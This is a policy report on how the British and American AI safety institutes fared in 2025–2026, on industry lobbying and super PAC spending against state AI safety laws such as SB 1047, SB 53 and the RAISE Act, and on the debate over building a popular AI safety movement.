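The report's first edition discussed bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but the second concentrates on risks from the most capable systems and leaves those subjects to other bodies, including a United Nations panel. *Whose Safety?* (2026) criticizes a similar narrowing in the safety frameworks that AI companies publish, which it says emerged from internal design without democratic deliberation. The report involves governments and outside reviewers far more than those frameworks do. But even though it recommends no policies, its choice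 of risks can influence policy by affecting which dangers governments read about.

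## The British and American AI safety institutes since 2025

Britain and the United States both removed "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes in 2025, but neither closed its institute. By late 2026 the British institute was well funded and had close links to other parts of government. The American institute had spent much of the year testing models, but it had no permanent director, had stopped publishing its results and had little influence over what the government did about the models it tested.

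### Britain's new name

The British AI Safety Institute (AISI) began under the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak. Labour won the election of July 2024 and soon shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had announced, but it kept the institute. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute.

The government said that AISI would focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, not on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. Kyle said that the institute's work would not change. Both statements could be true, because AISI had tested models for dangerous abilities from the start. The new name may have been meant partly for Washington. Three days earlier, at a summit in Paris, Vice President J. D. Vance had dismissed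 "hand-wringing about safety", and Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration.

Since narrowing its focus, AISI has kept working on the danger that most worries the AI safety network, that a system might escape human control. It could easily have dropped this work, which is not obviously a matter of crime or national security. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, and its website still lists alignment and control among its research subjects. AISI has also published a study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people, and found that recent open models, which anyone can download, match the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

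AISI has more than 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, reports that AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to regulation by other agencies. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds much of the AI safety network, so Transformer has some reason to think well of an institute that the network helped build.

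AISI's survival under a second party is encouraging, but Labour was never hostile to it.

### The repeal and the renaming in Washington

Donald Trump had promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, and did so on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. The repeal ended the requirement for developers to report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. The Commerce Department had proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it, so Trump could end the requirement without Congress or a new regulation.

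The American institute survived because the Commerce Department had set it up, and the repeal did not automatically undo that decision. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

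CAISI's new instructions were to make voluntary agreements with companies, test models for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, look for hidden dangers in foreign models, and oppose foreign regulation that would burden American companies. Opposing foreign regulation made the testing body something of an advocate for the industry, but testing for weapons and cyberattack capabilities had been central to the institute under Biden too. That September, CAISI published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

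### The American institute in 2026

In March 2026 CAISI was still taking on new projects, including one with the nonprofit OpenMined on testing AI systems without exposing confidential data. In April the White House forced out CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in the job. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Around the same time, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage CAISI, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which summarizes a report by the news site The Information. They were Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

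On 5 May CAISI, by then led by Chris Fall, announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. The agreements let government evaluators examine models before release, in classified settings if necessary (Edwards 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers often supplied models with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators could see what the models were capable of.

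Later that month the announcement disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. White House officials had told CAISI to remove it while they completed an executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal article that the Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. There is no sign that the administration also cancelled the agreements.

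Trump signed the order on 2 June. It asks developers to let the government test their most advanced models for up to 30 days before they share them with other trusted partners. A national security memo released around the same time named security officials in its section on AI threats but left out CAISI. Cairncross and others then told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. Some administration officials objected that the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing.

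The halt in CAISI's reports outlasted its stated reason. The White House met its deadline for a testing framework that summer, but MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that it had not made the framework public by early August. Members of Congress began asking that month why CAISI's reports had stopped, and the reports still had not resumed in November.

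CAISI's weakness was clearest when the government restricted models that CAISI had tested. The administration made Anthropic suspend foreigners' access to two of its most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. CAISI appears to have tested the technology days earlier, and someone briefed Fall on what it could do. But Transformer found that the outcome depended mostly on a struggle among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI. CAISI was also only marginally involved when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

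Fall resigned after a few months. The head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that contains CAISI, also became CAISI's acting director.

By 12 October, after Trump started calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in September, CAISI had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This change is weaker evidence about policy than the 2025 renaming, because the whole government was changing its vocabulary. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) describes a cable that applied the term to emails, speeches and job titles but did not change legal language. Marine Corps guidance, reported in The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026), defined "super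 intelligence" as covering the same technologies as the legal term "artificial intelligence".

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy and keep the United States in the lead. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it and reports directly to Trump and Wiles. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* lists the other leaders as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. None of these leaders comes from CAISSI.

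Eight days later The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to work under Kratsios and Cairncross. On 8 November the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) cited two former officials as saying that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two articles may describe the same arrangement, but they rely on unnamed sources and differ on whether staff would move.

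Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress findings that the industry disliked. Others thought that staff closer to Trump might gain prominence and perhaps money. A White House official told The Information that the reason was the Commerce Department's poor coordination with the people making decisions about AI. That complaint is plausible, given how little CAISI's tests counted in the dispute over Anthropic's models. But the White House had caused some of the weakness it now proposed to fix, because it had removed one director and stopped the reports.

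### What survived the changes

The new names are the least useful evidence of how much the institutes changed. Both dropped the word "safety", but AISI kept nearly all its work, and CAISI, renamed in 2025, kept testing models under a mandate that still covered the most dangerous abilities. Both governments dropped or played down subjects such as bias, which the AI safety network had cared about less than other critics of AI did. The network therefore lost less from the new mandates than the new names suggested.

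CAISI's technical staff also lasted longer than its leadership. In July 2026 Paul Christiano was still its head of AI safety, more than two years after he joined under Biden, and two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that testing and research were continuing. The Wall Street Journal had reported in June that evaluations were continuing internally. There is less evidence for the months after July. The Associated Press mentions departures without saying who left, and describes the centre as keeping a low profile on safety testing.

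CAISI no longer publishes, so other researchers cannot check its methods, and neither Congress nor the public can tell whether the government ignored a warning. AISI still publishes. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found and none that CAISI had. The reports show that AISI is the institute outsiders can learn from, but they may exaggerate the difference in the institutes' abilities, because CAISI does some of its testing in classified settings and its findings might not appear in a company's public report.

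The two institutes differ most in influence. AISI's staff have posts and contacts across the British government, though this is clearer evidence of access than of AISI having changed a decision. CAISI's staff had the relevant expertise and apparently had test results for Anthropic's models, yet politicians and advisers settled the matter largely without their involvement. Haas expected experts inside government to shape what officials believe about a problem, but the American officials who made this decision treated CAISI's tests as one technical input to a political argument.

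Party politics explains only part of the difference between the countries. Most of the leading developers are American, so a decision in Washington to restrict a model affects very large companies and involves the president's closest advisers. British ministers rarely face such a decision. Their institute can study American models without threatening anyone's business, as long as the companies keep giving it access.

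### How much money the institutes have

Published figures for CAISI's budget differ because they count different things.

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | Congress's appropriation for the 2026 fiscal year |
| About $15 million | The appropriation plus half of a $10 million loan spread over two years |
| $20 million a year | Spending that a House bill would authorize for 2027–2032 |
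| $100 million a year | Spending that an earlier House draft would have authorized for 2027–2029 |

The Associated Press uses the $10 million figure for CAISI's budget and puts it at about one-eighth of AISI's. Transformer uses the $15 million figure, which includes the loan, and says AISI has almost six times as much. Both comparisons put AISI's budget at roughly $80 million to $90 million a year, so the sources differ mainly on whether to count the loan. The loan, from a federal fund for modernizing technology, adds to what CAISI can spend now, but it will not recur each year as an appropriation might. AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

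The last two figures are only permission to spend. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year, and it could appropriate less.

### Neither institute can compel a company

Both institutes rely on companies to let them test models. AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no regulatory powers. No statute establishes it, so a minister could merge or close it without asking Parliament to repeal a law. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the companies that develop the most powerful models. That November, Kyle said the government would make the companies' testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into a more independent body, but in July 2026 AISI still had no direct power over the companies.

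CAISSI is in the same position, since no American company has to submit a model or act on the testers' findings, and no federal agency has to act on them. Trump's June order states that it does not authorize compulsory licensing or approval of new models, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The government does have power over AI companies, and the Commerce Department has used export controls against Anthropic. But that power belongs to other officials, who can use it whether or not CAISSI's tests support doing so.

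Voluntary testing also leaves room for private evaluators to compete with the government institutes. Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted such evaluators, and can limit their access or stop using them. In comments to the Associated Press, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on civil rights and technology, asked what role government testing would then play.

### The bills to give CAISI a legal basis

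Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and computer engineer, has led the effort to write CAISI into law. A bipartisan House task force he co-led in the previous Congress had recommended doing so, according to MeriTalk. On 4 June 2026, he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have given CAISI the $100 million a year, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that CAISI would also have certified private auditors to check large AI developers. The draft would also have blocked many state AI laws, which put off most Democrats. Its sponsors split it into 11 bills.

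One of these, the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), would establish the centre by law and rename it once more, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Obernolte introduced it on 18 June, and the House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 a week later. Obernolte also proposed raising the centre's authorized budget from $20 million to $100 million a year, but withdrew the amendment. He said nobody yet knew the right amount, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer's sources gave another reason, which was that a House rule kept the bill from exceeding a $20 million limit set by the committee that controls spending. The Science Committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he favoured more money but did not want the amount to endanger the bill. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat, withdrew an amendment on repaying the centre's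 loan.

The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), as drafted in June, would have prevented only some of what happened to CAISI that year:

- The Commerce Department would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term, so an administration could still remove one within days. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, even a fixed term might offer little protection.
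- The director could decide whether to publish an evaluation. That would answer the order to stop publishing, unless the administration chose a director who preferred secrecy. Information from a company would stay confidential unless the company agreed to release it.
- The White House would have to include the director in any formal process among agencies on AI policy. This might have helped in the dispute over Anthropic's models, though presidential advisers could still settle matters among themselves.
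- The centre would have no power to regulate, and the law creating it would expire after five years.

A statute would still help, because a Commerce secretary could no longer abolish the centre alone, and American agencies created by law have tended to last longer than those created by executive action. Stability might also make it easier to recruit staff, although the draft exempted only 15 technical experts from the normal rules on appointments and pay. But Congress could decline to fund the centre, as it did with the Office of Technology Assessment, and the centre's supporters would have to win another vote within five years.

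The centre also has support from the industry it tests. OpenAI lobbied administration officials in June to preserve CAISI's power, and published a policy blueprint that called for giving it more money and responsibility. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, praised the centre's sophisticated testing and its relationships with leading companies. OpenAI had reason to prefer CAISI, which was familiar, civilian and unable to block a release, to security agencies that might delay one without explaining why. Obernolte's bill would also prohibit governments from regulating a company's related activities on the basis of what the company told the centre. OpenAI's support therefore gives CAISI political backing, but mainly for voluntary testing, and it did not bring back the public reports.

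Other legislators want compulsory testing but would give much of the power to other agencies. In November, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill that would make developers submit powerful models to the National Security Agency, usually for 30 days, before release. The Commerce Department would write the regulations. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a proposal to let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous systems. Either proposal would give the government more control over AI companies, but might not expand CAISI's role.

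None of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte hoped to combine them and hold a vote in December. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*) and will take control in January. If H.R. 9363 has not become law by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

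## Industry campaigns against AI safety laws

No federal law makes American AI companies submit their models for testing, so the main attempts to bind them have come from the states. California's legislature passed a bill on catastrophic risk, SB 1047, in August 2024, and the governor vetoed it. Since then the industry's donors have spent tens of millions of dollars on elections, and its lobbyists have asked the federal government to override state laws. OpenAI and Anthropic have nevertheless supported some of the state laws that passed.

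### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. In California, outside groups can sponsor a bill, which usually means they help write and promote it. One of this bill's three sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organized the 2023 statement on extinction. The AI safety network's part in the bill is therefore easier to document than its part in President Biden's executive order.

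California's SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. It also covered versions that another company had spent at least $10 million modifying, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The final text of *SB 1047* would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. Developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut down any model they controlled.

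OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed California's AI safety bill. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an intense lobbying campaign. Opponents argued that a developer cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose tool, so the law should punish harmful uses instead. They also feared that companies would stop publishing open models, which anyone can modify. Supporters replied that only the developer can test a model before its release, and that the bill's $100 million threshold spared small companies.

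Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, opposed it. Anthropic asked Wiener to drop a proposed regulatory agency and to limit the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. After he made many of the changes, Anthropic told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

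Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered models based on their cost and computing power, so it would miss smaller models that might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it did not account for how people would use the models. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe and might have to act without Congress.

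Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of how they are used. His stated objections therefore cannot fully explain the veto. The two bills differ much more in what they require of companies, and his veto message mentioned that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. The lobbying probably influenced him, though nothing he wrote confirms it.

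### What California and New York gave up

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics, including Li, to advise him on regulating advanced models. Their June 2025 report emphasized transparency, and Wiener wrote much of it into SB 53.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Models costing over $100 million to train | Developers with annual revenue over $500 million |
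| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Developer publishes its plan for managing catastrophic risk |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
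| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

If a model took $1 billion of computing to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation that caused harm. SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer for breaking its own published plan, but the developer decides what the plan contains, much as the Basel Committee let large banks estimate their own risks.

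New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. It too would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition and made it similar to SB 53. The law keeps the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both governors were willing to make companies disclose risks but not to let a state decide whether a model was safe enough to release.

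### Leading the Future and its rivals

In August 2025, the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. A super PAC can spend unlimited money on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. The network wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, each gave the network $25 million. Brockman and his wife were also among its largest donors.

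Its model was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. Brown lost, and many politicians concluded that opposing the crypto industry was dangerous. But Ohio voted heavily for Donald Trump that year, so Brown might have lost anyway. He won back a Senate seat in 2026.

A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. Two former congressmen, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead it. Anthropic gave the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic had forbidden the use of the first gift for election advertising, which many news organizations had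 assumed it would fund. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had disclosed the restriction until Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors.

The restriction may matter less than it appears, because money for public education can free other donors' money for elections. Public First Action can also use the money for advertisements that praise a politician's position on AI without telling anyone how to vote. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that supports regulation (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*).

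Supporters of regulation were not badly outspent, at least in the primaries, though Transformer had expected them to be. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found from federal records that the two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, together spent $50.7 million on primaries. Leading the Future spent $27.38 million of that, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which would leave about $23 million for Public First.

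### Alex Bores's campaign for Congress

The networks spent $21.3 million of that $50.7 million, or 42%, on one candidate, Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's lead sponsor in the New York Assembly. He was running in a Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him. Its advertisements attacked his past job at the data company Palantir, not his views on AI.

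Groups that wanted stronger regulation spent more than $19 million supporting Bores, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. More than $13 million came from Public First's Democratic arm. Another $3.3 million came from a group funded by Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency executive and Anthropic investor, and $2.5 million from a group backed by AI workers and people with links to effective altruism. Bores lost to Micah Lasher on 23 June by about 39% to 35%.

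Bores's side spent more than twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him, so his defeat does not show that the industry's money beat him. Lasher had endorsements from Hochul and the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and at least $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Bores's chance of winning on a prediction market rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race to 31% the day before the vote. The attacks may have helped him by attracting sympathetic press coverage and donors, though he might have gained anyway as voters got to know him.

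Leading the Future also wanted to discourage other politicians from regulating AI. Lasher was hardly an example of its success, since he supported a national moratorium on building data centres and disowned both sides' super PACs in his victory speech. Many Democrats campaigned against the industry that autumn. Some politicians may have kept quiet to avoid becoming a target, but that would leave little evidence.

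### The November 2026 elections

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate races over the election cycle, according to Stan. After the primaries, both super PAC networks mostly avoided close races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, largely on candidates expected to win.

The network's largest gamble failed when Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Two super PACs linked to the network had spent $4.8 million supporting her, and her opponent called her "Data Center Darline". The network's Republican arm also spent more than $500,000 each on House candidates in Montana and North Carolina, and both lost. But Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat whom the network had supported in his primary, kept his seat.

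The Republicans Public First backed also did badly, while its Democrats did better. It gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and won Pelosi's old seat. A third organization, Guardrails Alliance, spent heavily against the Montana Republican and Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, and both candidates lost.

Most Republicans supported by Public First lost, as did most of those supported by Leading the Future, which points to a national swing against their party. If AI industry money had caused the losses, the Public First group should have done noticeably better than the other. *Takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections* (Zimmermann, 2026) attributes the swing to Trump's agenda, the Iran war and rising costs.

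AI may have contributed to the swing. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But polls before the election had found that voters did not rank AI high among the issues that would decide their votes, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). In both cases, concern about AI combines or competes with worries about jobs and electricity bills, so neither finding measures support for laws against catastrophic risk.

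Some of the industry's donors had already lost confidence in the strategy. Brockman withdrew a further gift of $25 million in September, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which cites the *New York Times*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election and says it will spend again in 2028.

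### Who stopped the moratorium on state laws

Industry can also defeat state laws through federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

People outside the AI safety network did most to defeat the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, wrote to congressional leaders to oppose it, and so did 40 state attorneys general from both parties. Child-safety groups feared that it would block laws on chatbots and sexual deepfakes. Populist conservatives such as Steve Bannon and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene saw it as a gift to large technology companies.

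The crucial senator was Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect children online and her state's musicians, whose voices AI can copy. On 29 June she and Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's chief advocate, agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for laws protecting both groups. Other opponents objected that the exceptions were too weak, and the next day she abandoned the deal and moved to delete the moratorium. Cruz, who could no longer win, voted with her. The 99 votes for deletion therefore greatly overstate how many senators wanted states to regulate AI.

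Groups concerned with catastrophic risk, including one led by Carson, also lobbied against the moratorium. They could join a powerful coalition because the moratorium threatened almost every kind of state AI law. A narrower proposal might not attract the same allies again.

### Executive action and the FRONTIER Act

Republican leaders tried again that November to preempt state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but failed again. Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement that some state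 laws were already preempted.

None of these measures is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state law. But a state may weaken its law before a court rules. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one after Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued. The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but the state had already delayed the original law, and the governor had disliked it since he signed it.

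The industry's main argument is that different rules in different states raise costs, especially for small companies. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that a single national standard would leave the federal budget about $600 billion better off over the years to 2035, mostly because companies would adopt AI faster and tax revenue would rise. That figure rests on the association's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In May 2026 the association asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it.

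In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have blocked some state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act. It would require developers of the largest models to report incidents, assess risks and undergo independent audits. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

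The act would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. It would not affect state laws that protect children or apply to users of AI. Governors and child-safety groups would keep much of what they fought for in 2025, but the AI safety network could no longer get states to pass laws like SB 53. The network would have to rely on the federal duties being strong enough to make up for that loss.

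On 19 November Trahan proposed making the federal rules a floor instead. If federal law gave companies seven days to report an incident, a state could require a report within three days but could not allow fifteen. By December Obernolte had not accepted the change, and Lau and colleagues report that she may proceed without him. Her position will be stronger in the new Congress, but Trump could veto the bill. Some Republicans also oppose broad preemption. At a December debate, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

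### Whether companies accepted oversight or shaped it

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Anthropic and OpenAI said they supported it but also asked for a federal law. In 2026 they supported some of California's new AI bills. Illinois passed a law that year requiring outside audits, which SB 53 had left out. In July Anthropic said that "transparency alone is insufficient", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026). At least part of the industry seems to genuinely accept oversight.

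The timing suggests that the companies also influenced the laws they accepted. Birnbaum reports in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* that OpenAI had lobbied aggressively against state safety rules. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed a European code or a testing agreement with CAISI. It supported the RAISE Act only after the act no longer banned releasing dangerous models, and its president, Brockman, kept funding the campaign against the act's author. He gave his own money, not OpenAI's, but he had an obvious interest in the company's future.

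Anthropic's record fits the first reading better. Anthropic helped weaken the enforcement provisions of SB 1047, but the version it cautiously favoured still prohibited unreasonably dangerous releases. SB 53's main duties fall on Anthropic and its largest rivals and spare smaller companies, which gives little support to critics' charge that Anthropic wants regulation that hinders competitors.

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The external auditor resembles the one SB 1047 would have required, but a company could dismiss this one without breaking the law. The companies gave up little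 by signing, so their signatures are weaker evidence of their attitude to oversight than their response to the FRONTIER Act will be, which would make audits compulsory and let the government suspend a model.

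## Whether AI safety can rely on its expert base

The AI safety network gained most of its influence through research, jobs in government and money from a few donors. By 2025 some people who wanted stronger AI policy thought the network also needed public support. Others thought a popular campaign would do more harm than good, or that experts should first be blunter with politicians.

### Concern, salience and turnout

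Many people say they are worried about AI when pollsters ask. *The current bottleneck is political will*, a 2026 essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, collects some of the figures. YouGov found that the share of people who expected AI to harm society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. In another YouGov poll that June, 43% were concerned that AI might cause human extinction. In an August 2024 Pew survey, larger shares were highly concerned about misinformation (66%) and job losses (56%).

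Salience was much lower. When Gallup asked Americans to name the country's most important problem, only about 1% said AI. Pew left AI off its list of 24 national problems in February 2025, though that is better evidence of what Pew thought worth asking than of what voters thought. These polls are old for such a fast-moving subject. The exit poll of November 2026 is newer, but its question combined AI and data centres. In a 2025 survey by the research group Seismic, existential risk ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group.

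Few people have joined AI safety protests. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* estimates that a few dozen to a couple of hundred people marched on Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026. By comparison, nearly 400 people went to one suburban meeting about the Sentinel missiles in 1968. Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, said that people who understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting", according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* The campaign group ControlAI has more than 200,000 people on its mailing list, but signing up takes much less commitment than marching.

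### Leicht's case against a movement

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argued against trying to build a popular movement. His best evidence was the Senate's defeat of the moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025. He thinks senators rejected it because they believed the opposition was genuine. A few thousand activists have few votes, but politicians treat them as a sign of what many other people think. If safety donors had organized the activists, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed all the opposition as staged.

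Leicht also doubts that a movement would keep asking for useful things. AI policy has to change with the technology, and large campaigns struggle to change their demands. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because they can count deaths, but nobody can see whether the risk of extinction has fallen. People who joined because of jobs or the environment might then take the campaign in another direction.

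Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the constituencies that have organized will shape the result. Staying small also does not protect the network from what Leicht worries about most, because he reports that senior officials already dismiss much of the advice they can trace to the network's major funders.

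He also fears that extremists would discredit the experts. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public forum. PauseAI condemned the attack. Congress took much more interest in AI risk later that year, so the attack does not seem to have done lasting damage.

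Researchers at Social Change Lab argue that disruptive groups can sometimes help more moderate groups. They credit Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads, with drawing attention to home insulation, which let moderate groups win policy changes. Leicht accepts that this can work when the moderates are clearly separate from the radicals. He thinks such separation is unlikely in AI safety, where the same donors might fund both.

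### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI, a British nonprofit, focuses on politicians. Gabriel Alfour, who devised its strategy, argued in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026) that most politicians and voters have never heard of the risk of extinction from AI, and that think tanks worry too much about looking respectable. ControlAI's staff therefore describe the risk bluntly to legislators and ask them to sign a public statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

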